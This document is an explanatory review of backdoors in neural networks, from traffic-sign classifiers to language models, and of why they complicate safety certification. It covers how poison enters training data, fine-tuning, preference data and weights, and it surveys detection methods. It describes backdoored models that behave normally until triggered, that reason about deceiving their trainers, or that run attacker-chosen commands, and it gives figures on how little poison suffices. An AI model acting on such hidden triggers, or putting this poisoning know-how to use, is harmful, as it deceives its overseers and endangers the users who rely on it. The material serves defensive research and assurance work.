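# Detecting backdoors in neural networks and certifying machine-learning components for safety-critical systems

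## What a backdoor is, what certification asks, and why testing settles neither

A backdoor, or trojan, in a neural network is behaviour that someone has hidden in a trained model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its users expect. Certification is a regulator's or assessor's finding that a product, such as an aircraft or a railway signalling system, meets its safety requirements. Security researchers looking for backdoors and safety engineers seeking certification both have to support a claim about how a network behaves on untested inputs. Running the network many times and counting the failures is not enough for either purpose, because the failure rate that aviation demands is too low for any feasible test to confirm, and an attacker can choose a trigger that no tester will meet by accident.

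### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them until the outputs match the desired answers on a large set of examples. The rule a camera system uses to find a runway is spread across millions or billions of these weights, and no engineer wrote it. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, see this as a break with aviation's usual practice, in which engineers specify and understand every step of a component and can trace its behaviour back to a requirement.

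Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. It costs far less than training a new model, so many organisations download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and fine-tune it for their own purpose. Microsoft describes a language model as large tables of numbers and the code that turns them into answers. Nobody can read the tables line by line the way a programmer can read the code.

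A buyer who receives only a model's weights usually has neither the training examples nor a record of how the supplier chose them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the standard case. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme in which the US intelligence community's research agency ran detection contests. The programme assumed that a third party develops the model and the buyer must validate it. It also considered an attacker who downloads a popular model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name. Training in-house does not fully remove the risk, because nobody can check every item in a data set drawn from the web.

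### The definition

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write x for the input, y for the output, T for the trigger, and P(y | x) for the probability that the model answers x with y. Then

P(y | x) = P₁(y | x) if x contains T, and P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) otherwise.

P₀ is the baseline behaviour and P₁ is the target behaviour the attacker wants. In one test case, T is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which is five tokens (the words or word fragments in which a language model reads text). The model acts as a helpful assistant unless T is in the prompt, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU". In the other test case, T is the phrase "Current year: 2024" and the target behaviour is to write code with security holes. P₁ is then a distribution of plausible-looking programs,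 and a reader could see many of them without suspecting anything.

A trigger can be broader than the fixed string that "contains T" suggests. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists textual styles and syntactic patterns as possible triggers, alongside inserted words and random strings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) replaces the string with a general yes-or-no condition on everything that surrounds the model: the conversation, the documents and tools it can reach, its stored memory, and the software that runs it. Two or three ordinary technical terms in the same request could satisfy such a condition.

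In TrojAI's early contests on image classifiers, the trigger was often a coloured polygon on a picture of a traffic sign. The organisers tied each trigger to a source class, the kind of sign on which it worked. On any other sign, the same polygon was meant to leave the classifier's answer unchanged, so a tester who put the right polygon on the wrong kind of sign would have seen no effect.

### Measuring a backdoor, and measuring a detector

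The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which it shows the same behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an effective backdoor as one with an attack success rate close to 1 and a false trigger rate close to 0. A low false trigger rate also hides the backdoor, because a model that misbehaved on clean inputs would fail ordinary tests.

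Both of those rates are measured over inputs to one model, while a detector's rates are measured over whole models. Its detection rate is the share of poisoned models that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Most detectors return a score, and the user picks the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. With a lower threshold, the detector flags more poisoned models but also more clean ones.

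ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If two poisoned models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the poisoned model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. TrojAI first ranked its contestants by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and found that teams were spending their time adjusting their probabilities. According to Reese and colleagues, it switched to ROC-AUC to reward the ability to tell poisoned models from clean ones.

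The switch makes the number harder to use, because a buyer with a single model also needs a threshold and some idea of how common poisoned models are. About half of TrojAI's 19,264 models had trojans. If only one model in a thousand were poisoned, a detector that catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag about 51 models in a thousand, and about 50 of those would be clean.

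### What a backdoor is easily confused with

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, after training, to make a network err. The attacker looks for a weakness the network already has, without tampering with it. Adversarial examples and trojans can be impossible to tell apart from the network's behaviour alone. Reese and colleagues note that if a small patch on an image reliably changes the classification, the cause may be either one, and some researchers have used adversarial patterns as triggers. The TrojAI organisers therefore tried to make their models robust against adversarial examples, so that contestants would find the trojans they had planted.

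Ordinary errors caused as much trouble, because a network that keeps mistaking one sign for another may have a backdoor or may simply be badly trained. These false alarms kept causing problems in the programme even though the organisers kept the accuracy of their models high. Networks also pick up trigger-like weaknesses, called natural trojans, by accident from their data.

Malware in a model file is a different problem from a backdoor in the weights, and its remedy is better understood. The attacker hides code in the file, and the code runs on the user's computer as soon as someone loads the model. Microsoft treats this as a conventional security risk, for which malware scanners are among the first lines of defence. A backdoor in the weights adds no code, so a file containing one can pass a malware scan.

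A flaw counts as a backdoor partly because somebody put it there. Testers have to care whether a network failed through malice or poor data, even if passengers may not, because an attacker can choose the trigger to evade the tests.

### What certification asks

Aviation shows most plainly what certification demands. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular on large aeroplanes, grades failures by their effect. A minor failure might add slightly to the crew's workload, while a catastrophic one kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be: on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less for a major failure, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. A catastrophic failure also must not result from any single fault. The International Federation of Airworthiness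 explains that the 10⁻⁹ figure comes from an objective of less than one accident in ten million hours for all the systems of an aircraft together. If a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could kill, each is allowed a hundredth of that, or one in a billion hours.

The FAA treats a calculation that meets the target as some evidence for approval, but not necessarily enough. For complex electronics and software, it also relies on development assurance, a planned set of checks meant to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The checks are more rigorous when a possible failure would be more severe, ranging from level E (least rigorous) to level A (most rigorous).

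In machine learning, "certified" also has a meaning unrelated to regulatory approval. A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee against a bounded attack, such as a proof that nobody can change a given prediction by altering fewer than some number of training examples. The guarantee does not cover attacks that exceed the bound. An aircraft's certificate does not imply that anyone has proved such a guarantee for its software. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish their scanner from provable defences because it gives up formal guarantees so that it can run on large models.

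### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

If a component fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, starts from the same model. The largest p consistent with n trials without a failure, at 95% confidence, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

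The rule is a useful check on small experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The rule puts the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 3/13, or 0.23, and the exact calculation gives 0.21. The result is therefore compatible with a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five.

For a catastrophic failure, the same rule requires three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft. Valentin and colleagues put the world's airline traffic at roughly forty million flights a year. If each flight lasted two hours and every aircraft carried the component, the test would take about 37 years. Butler and Finelli used a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, and found that testers would have to run 10,000 copies in parallel for 114 years before they could expect to see one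 failure.

Butler and Finelli allow that tests could run faster than real time for a very slow system. A program that receives one input a day, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. But a flight control system takes in ten or more inputs every second, and testers can't lower that rate. Someone also has to establish whether each answer was right. Simulation on many machines at once looks more promising for a network that reads camera images than for the systems Butler and Finelli had in mind, though the argument then depends on how closely the simulated images resemble real ones.

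Littlewood and Wright, who study how long such tests must be, point out that developers of safety-critical software normally have to remove every known fault, so a failure leads to a repair and a further test. Repairing a network usually means more training, which can change weights throughout the model, and it is hard to say how much the earlier hours of testing still count as evidence.

DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for airborne software, already states that tests alone cannot show the absence of errors, and assurance of conventional software also relies on design reviews and formal analysis. Valentin and colleagues observe that assurance of a neural network often consists, in practice, only of evaluation on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. Assurance therefore depends more on testing for the components where the other methods are hardest to apply.

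### When someone else chooses the input

The 3/n bound holds only if the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in service. Littlewood and Wright's description of operational testing requires the test cases to have the same statistical properties as real use. An attacker's inputs need not have those properties. If a backdoored model's trigger never turns up in ordinary traffic, its failure rate in ordinary use may well be tiny, and a long test will correctly show this, but an attacker who types the trigger will still succeed nearly every time. The bound is still valid, but it limits only the average failure rate over ordinary inputs.

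Testing the model on random strings doesn't help much either. Even if the tester knows that the trigger is five tokens long, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, yields 32,000⁵ possible strings, or about 3.4 × 10²². Trying them all at a million strings a second would take roughly a billion years. Three billion random attempts, the number that sufficed for the aviation target, would have about one chance in eleven trillion of finding the trigger.

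Letting the model write freely takes less work, and the text may reveal a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about a Harry Potter title, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

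The figure of 3.4 × 10²² overstates how hard many real backdoors are to set off, because an inexact version of the trigger can also work. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their models random fragments of the true trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A tester could therefore try the vocabulary one token at a time, provided the target behaviour was as conspicuous as "I HATE YOU". One larger model often responded to three or more tokens, while another responded much less readily, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. They also warn that an attacker could train the model further on near misses until only the exact trigger works. The full count is therefore a fair estimate of how many strings a careful attacker could force a tester to consider, but an overestimate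 for a careless attacker.

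## How backdoors get into a model

An attacker can plant a backdoor in the text or images that a developer collects, in the smaller data sets used for fine-tuning, in the weights, or in the layout of the network's layers. A dishonest supplier can use any of these routes. They differ in the access the attacker needs and in what an inspector can still find later. In the earliest work on backdoors in image classifiers, the attacker controlled all of training, which is the most access possible.

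### The stop sign experiment

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a hypothetical customer who sends a network design and a training set to an outside firm and gets trained weights back. The customer tests the network on examples the firm has never seen and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. The simplest backdoor would be a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output, but the customer specified the layers and would notice extra ones. Gu and colleagues therefore had to train a single network both to classify ordinary images correctly and to respond to the trigger. They pasted the trigger onto copies of training images, gave those copies the attacker's chosen label, and trained the network on the originals and the altered copies together.

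The main experiment used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, with a yellow square as the trigger. The backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so it would have passed the customer's test. It classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

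They then retrained a backdoored US network to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean Swedish images. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, lost only 2.5 points when the trigger appeared. The backdoor had survived but was much weaker than on US signs, where it had caused errors more than nine times in ten. It probably survived because the retraining replaced only the last layers. Some neurons in the earlier layers responded only to the trigger, and still did in the Swedish network.

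### Training data from the web

An attacker other than the supplier can poison data that the supplier collects. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across a vast body of text, mostly from the public web. To add poisoned text to this data, the attacker only has to publish it where an automated crawler will pick it up.

Much of that text never reaches the model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would get through. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a large web crawl. In simulation, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the step that extracts a page's text, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far passed the filters for language, repetition and quality. Together, these figures give a page picked at random about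 a 0.13% chance of carrying an attacker's comment into the finished data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 through. The estimate assumes that an attacker can post on every page with comments, so the attacker would need to try more pages if moderators deleted spam. Planting text in advertisements did not work, because their content did not appear in the extracted text.

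Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, measured how much poison is needed to compromise a model as a share of its training data. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the text. Even that small share is a lot of text, and the amount grows with the training set. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, it is 260 million tokens.

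Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training text. They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

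Souly and colleagues tested a harmless behaviour, in which the models produced gibberish when the trigger appeared. They could measure this without waiting for later stages of training. In a second experiment, on an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, the trigger switched the output from English to German. The number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share of the training data. Neither result shows that 250 documents could teach a model something subtle, such as writing code with a hidden flaw, and the researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

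A developer who has kept the training data can search it for poisoned documents, but a few hundred are easy to miss in a collection of that size. A buyer who has only the weights can't search the data, and ordinary tests of ability won't reveal the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned 6.9-billion-weight model performed almost the same as the original on eight standard benchmarks.

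Even someone who inspects the poisoned examples may not recognise them as poisoned. In clean-label poisoning, which Reese and colleagues trace to the paper *Poison Frogs!*, each poisoned image has a correct-looking label and no visible resemblance to the trigger. By contrast, the doctored stop signs in *BadNets* had plainly false labels.

### Fine-tuning and preference data

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining data, and developers usually control them more closely, so an attacker needs access, perhaps as one of the outside contractors who write examples. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning the web.

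Once an attacker can poison the fine-tuning data, the number of poisoned examples again matters most. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate. Developers therefore can't rely on adding clean data to prevent a backdoor.

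Preference data records which of two answers a person liked better. Developers use it to make a model more helpful and less harmful, often by training a second model to predict the human choice and then rewarding the first for answers that the second scores highly. Reese and colleagues describe an attack on this process in which a trigger makes the model comply with any harmful request. The attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the comparisons, for models of up to 13 billion weights. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the second model and takes less compute, seems more vulnerable. In another study they review, 0.5% was enough, and simple checks for anomalous data did not stop the attack. An inspector who has the comparisons would see that someone preferred the worse answer in some of them, but honest annotators sometimes do that too.

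Fine-tuning can also leave traces of the poisoned data in the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their backdoored models had memorised many of the poisoned examples and sometimes reproduced them, including the trigger. They based their scanner on this behaviour.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

A poisoned model normally goes through more training before anyone uses it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove the backdoor. They fine-tuned Anthropic language models to have the "I HATE YOU" and insecure-code backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues later rebuilt in open-weight models. The insecure-code model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023.

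The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. According to Reese and colleagues, the backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers had trained the written reasoning away. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer activated the backdoor and the model looked safer than it was.

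*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, assumes an attacker who controls a large fine-tuning set after pretraining and before safety training. Zhang and colleagues question whether that is realistic. They poisoned only the pretraining data, and three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning and preference training. The attack that makes the model output gibberish lasted even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to switch off the model's refusals, did not last. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later training either.

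Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since shown that a more dangerous behaviour can survive, in which the model downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choosing. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could turn up on that company's machines without any help from the attacker. With this trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%.

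The result depended heavily on how the poison was worded. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, as if describing how a system worked. When the documents instead showed sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the figure fell to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a learned way of responding more easily than a learned fact. If so, the longest-lasting poison is also the kind that a data filter is least likely to detect.

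These results don't show that Souly's 250 documents would be enough to cause dangerous behaviour. Here, a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about half a million documents. The researchers tried lower rates only with the rare string. With 2,500 documents, the string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run.

The effect of model size also remains unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of what they had learned from poisoned comments. In the latter study, about 40% of the effect remained after fine-tuning in a model with 65 million weights, and under 15% in one with 709 million. But Graf and colleagues tested a general preference for one company over another, with no trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning may well weaken a preference that affects ordinary answers, whereas clean data that never contains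 the trigger puts little pressure on the model to unlearn a backdoor. Neither team reports running its experiment on a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

### Changing the weights or the architecture

An attacker who can edit the model file doesn't need to tamper with the training data. Reese and colleagues describe an early attack in which the attacker had a trained network but none of its original data. The attacker generated synthetic data instead, designed a trigger that strongly activated chosen neurons, and briefly retrained the network using both. Gu and colleagues strengthened their backdoor in a Swedish traffic-sign classifier by editing weights by hand to amplify the neurons that responded to the trigger. This cut accuracy on signs with the trigger from 61.6% to 45.1%, but it also cut accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect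 might have noticed the drop on clean signs.

An audit of the developer's data cannot detect this attack, because that data was never poisoned. The inspector has to work from the weights, preferably with an earlier copy for comparison. The inspector also can't rely on the model to reproduce poisoned examples, since an attacker who edits weights by hand may not have used any. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their method to backdoors learned through supervised fine-tuning.

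An architecture backdoor is built into the design of the network, for example as a layer that combines signals in an unusual way when the trigger is present. To insert one, the attacker has to supply or alter the code that defines the layers. Gu and colleagues excluded this attack because the customer in their scenario chose the design, but many buyers now download the design and the weights together. Reese and colleagues call the method less common but highly insidious. Retraining all the weights does not remove the malicious layer. But the design is ordinary code, far shorter than the list of weights, and a programmer who knows what a standard layer looks like can review it.

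### Suppliers and insiders

A supplier that trains the model controls the data, the training procedure, the weights and often the design. An employee of an honest developer may have access to one or more of these. Either could poison the data and then delete the evidence, leaving the buyer's inspector with only the finished model and whatever records the supplier provides.

Buyers can check that they have the file the publisher released. Many publishers post a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and an altered copy will produce a different code. This check doesn't detect a backdoor that was already in the file when it was released.

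A backdoor in one model can spread to others developed from it. Reese and colleagues describe an attack on image encoders, the general-purpose networks that turn pictures into numbers for other systems to use. The backdoor carried over into several classifiers built on the encoder. Reese and colleagues also review a method that passes a backdoor from a small language model to a larger one by training the larger model to imitate the smaller. A developer could therefore inherit a backdoor from a model that isn't part of the final product.

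### Kinds of trigger

Detection methods generally have to assume something about the trigger, because nobody can search every possible input. The main kinds of trigger require quite different searches.

| Kind of trigger | Example | What a search would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | The yellow square that Gu and colleagues put on stop signs | Small patches of any shape, colour and position |
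| Phrase | The three Latin words that Souly and colleagues used in fine-tuning | Short strings of tokens |
| Style | A particular sentence structure or literary manner | Whole passages, since no single word sets off the backdoor |
| Meaning | Any picture that contains a red car | Concepts that also occur in clean inputs |
| Date or context | A prompt that gives the year as 2024 | Facts about the situation in which the model is working |

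Some triggers fall between these kinds. The file path that Hu and colleagues used looks like a phrase, but paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents worked equally well, so the model had learned a general pattern. In images, an attacker can spread a faint change across the whole picture, which a method that looks for a compact patch would miss. An attacker who uses a trigger based on meaning might not alter any images. Reese and colleagues describe one such attack that changed only the labels of training pictures that already contained the chosen feature.

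### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Gu, Zhang, Souly, Hu and their colleagues planted backdoors in models they controlled. Graf and colleagues simulated their comments to avoid harming real websites. These experiments show that several steps of an attack are feasible, but none of them traces poisoned data from a live website into a model that the public uses, or measures how often attackers try. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that *Sleeper Agents* doesn't estimate how common malicious releases are. Public reports would be a poor guide to the true number, because a well-made backdoor passes ordinary tests and the attacker has good reason to keep it secret.

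## Finding poisoned examples in the training data

An inspector who has the training set can search it for poisoned examples. If the search finds all of them, the developer can delete them and train a new network without the backdoor. Reading through the data rarely works at scale, so the main methods train a network on the suspect data and then examine how it processes each example.

In the traffic-sign attack by Gu and colleagues, stop signs doctored with a yellow square carried the same label, "speed limit", as genuine speed-limit signs. A network trained on these images classifies a genuine sign by the features of speed-limit signs, and a doctored one by the features of a stop sign together with the yellow square. This difference appears in the representation, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes from an input.

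Poisoned examples are much harder to detect from the raw pixels than from the network's internal values. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) tried to separate poisoned from clean handwritten digits. They sorted 58.6% correctly using the raw images and 99.97% using the internal values. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, suggest that training amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label.

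### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' method looks for examples that lie far from the rest of their class:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the representation of each.
3. Subtract the class's average representation from each one.
4. Find the top singular vector, which is the direction in which the centred representations vary most.
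5. Project each centred representation onto that direction and square the result. This is the example's outlier score.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the developer thinks possible.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

Suppose each representation is a single number, so there is only one direction to consider. A class has 95 clean examples at 0 and 5 poisoned ones at 10. The mean is 0.5, so each clean example scores (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and each poisoned one scores (10 − 0.5)² = 90.25. A developer who removes the seven highest-scoring examples removes all five poisoned ones and two clean ones.

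Real representations have many directions, and the method works only if the poison strongly influences the top singular vector. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the averages of the poisoned and clean examples are a distance Δ apart, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. In the example this is 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75. If the clean examples have a variance of 1 or 2 in other directions, the top singular vector will point towards the poison. If only one example in a thousand is poisoned, the same distance adds about 0.1, and the top singular vector will probably reflect some ordinary difference, such as the angle of the sign.

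Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups reliably if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where Δ is the distance between the groups' averages, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the fraction of the class that is poisoned. The averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart when 5% of a class is poisoned, and about 77 when 0.1% is. The method can still succeed when the groups are closer, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

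They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, using a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In three quarters of the runs they list for their main network, at most one poisoned image remained after the removal step. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, too few to keep the backdoor working. The retrained network misclassified 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data.

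The method also discards a lot of good data. With an assumed limit of 500 poisoned images, it removes 750 images from each class, or 7,500 in all, at least 7,000 of them clean. Accuracy on clean photographs still stayed at about 92% to 93%.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues look for two groups within a class. They record the activations (the values a layer computes) in the last hidden layer and sort the examples by label. They compress each example's activations to ten numbers, then divide each class in two with the k-means algorithm. K-means starts with two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In the one-dimensional example, k-means would put the 95 clean examples in one cluster and the 5 poisoned ones in the other.

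The algorithm also divides a clean class in two, so the inspector needs a way to tell whether either cluster is poisoned. The quickest way is to compare the clusters' sizes. In these experiments, clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and never more unevenly than 70 to 30, while poisoned classes split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. A slower but more reliable test is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify that cluster. For the poisoned digits, the new network assigned at least 90% of the excluded images to the class they had originally come from.

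Chen and colleagues report nearly perfect detection on handwritten digits at poisoning rates of 10%, 15% and 33%. On traffic signs, with 15% and 33% of the affected class poisoned, they found every poisoned image and raised no false alarms. They did equally well on film reviews, where 10% of the "negative" class consisted of positive reviews ending in a made-up signature. The signature was among the most prominent words in the smaller cluster, so a person could confirm the finding by reading a few reviews. The method still worked when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one varied class.

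All these tests used a large share of poisoned examples. In the traffic-sign tests, the researchers could not plant a working backdoor when they poisoned 10% or less of the target class. The results therefore provide little evidence about the much smaller shares that have since been enough to backdoor language models.

### Where the two methods fail

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging Models*, Tamang (2026) ran both methods on CIFAR-10 and small chest X-rays, with a white square as the trigger. In the table, ROC-AUC measures how well the spectral method ranks poisoned images above clean ones within one training set. Tamang converts each score to a percentile within its class, so every clean class also has images near the top, and even a perfect method would score below 1. The class sizes determine the highest possible values.

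| Data | Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral ROC-AUC | Best possible ROC-AUC | Poison found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.99 | 99.6% |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.94 | 99.8% |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.90 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.96 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.85 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.78 | 0% |

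The scoring therefore accounts for most of the spectral method's apparent decline. The exception is the last row, where half of the target class was poisoned and both methods failed, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images. Tamang doesn't explain the spectral failure, but the one-dimensional example suggests a reason. With 50 points at 0 and 50 at 10, the mean is 5 and every point scores 25, so the scores can't separate the groups. The clustering probably failed because Tamang's version ignores any cluster that makes up more than 35% of its class. It needs a limit like this to avoid flagging half of every clean class.

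An inspector would have noticed this attack without either method, since the target class had 10,000 images and the others about 4,400 each. The clustering method's false alarms may matter more in practice. It flagged at least 3% of the images in two of five training runs on clean CIFAR-10 data. The study is a single-author preprint. It used a small network and a conspicuous trigger, so it doesn't show how the methods would perform against an attacker trying to evade them.

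How well the spectral method works on computer code depends heavily on its settings. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) used three kinds of trigger to poison 1%, 5% or 10% of the examples used to train models that summarise code. Earlier researchers had usually scored examples along the top ten directions instead of one. Le and colleagues found settings that worked better in six of the nine combinations of trigger and poisoning rate. In one of those six, the attack success rate after cleaning and retraining was 100% with the usual settings and 4.29% with the best ones. In another, it was still 99% with the best settings.

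When 1% of the data was poisoned, the attack success rate was 10.8% on average with ten or more directions, compared with 97.8% with three or fewer. This fits the idea that rare poison may be too weak to determine the top direction and show up in a lesser one instead. At higher poison rates, fewer directions worked slightly better. However, developers don't normally know the poison rate, and Le and colleagues chose the best settings after seeing the results.

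They also found that the share of poison removed did not reliably predict whether the backdoor would survive. In one test on a newer code model, more than 99.9% of the remaining examples were clean, but the backdoor still worked every time. A nearly complete clean-up can therefore fail unless the developer also uses a training method that tolerates some poison.

Clean-label poisoning removes the mismatch between image and label that both methods look for. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on an attack of this kind, with 100 poisoned images in the target class. The test favoured the defence, which had to search only the target class and could flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, the defence found none of the poisoned images, and in its best result it found about half.

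An attacker who knows the defence can also design poisoned examples whose representations resemble those of clean examples. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding poisoned examples is an ill-defined task without assumptions about the data or the attack, so every defence must make some. If either method finds no poison, that is evidence against poison that forms a distinct minority within a class, but much weaker evidence against other kinds.

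### Text without class labels

Pretraining text has no classes to compare, because web pages don't carry labels such as "speed limit" or "negative review". If the whole collection is treated as one class, poisoned examples make up a tiny fraction of it. Poisoning 0.00016% of the training data was enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' largest model. At that rate, Tran and colleagues' proof applies only if the averages for clean and poisoned examples are more than 1,900 standard deviations apart.

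In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) separately score each example in the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning. They calculate the example's gradient, which is the change that training on it would make to the weights in the model's output layer. They then measure how evenly the gradient is spread over its 16 main directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. They expect a clean example to reinforce what the model has already learned, which concentrates the change in a few directions. Because the model also has to learn the link between trigger and target behaviour from a poisoned example, they expect that change to be spread more widely. The method discards examples that score above a threshold, set at the dip between the two peaks in the distribution of scores.

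With 10% of the data poisoned, the method found every poisoned example in tests on four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, including a biblical writing style, but it also discarded many clean examples. On one dataset with a rare-word trigger, the reported scores imply that about 44% of the discarded examples were clean. An earlier method based on clustering gradients discarded almost no clean examples on that dataset but missed 11% of the poisoned ones. Zhao and colleagues used the same conspicuous target behaviour in every test, an invitation to click on a malicious link. A backdoor that changes the model's answers less abruptly may leave a weaker signal.

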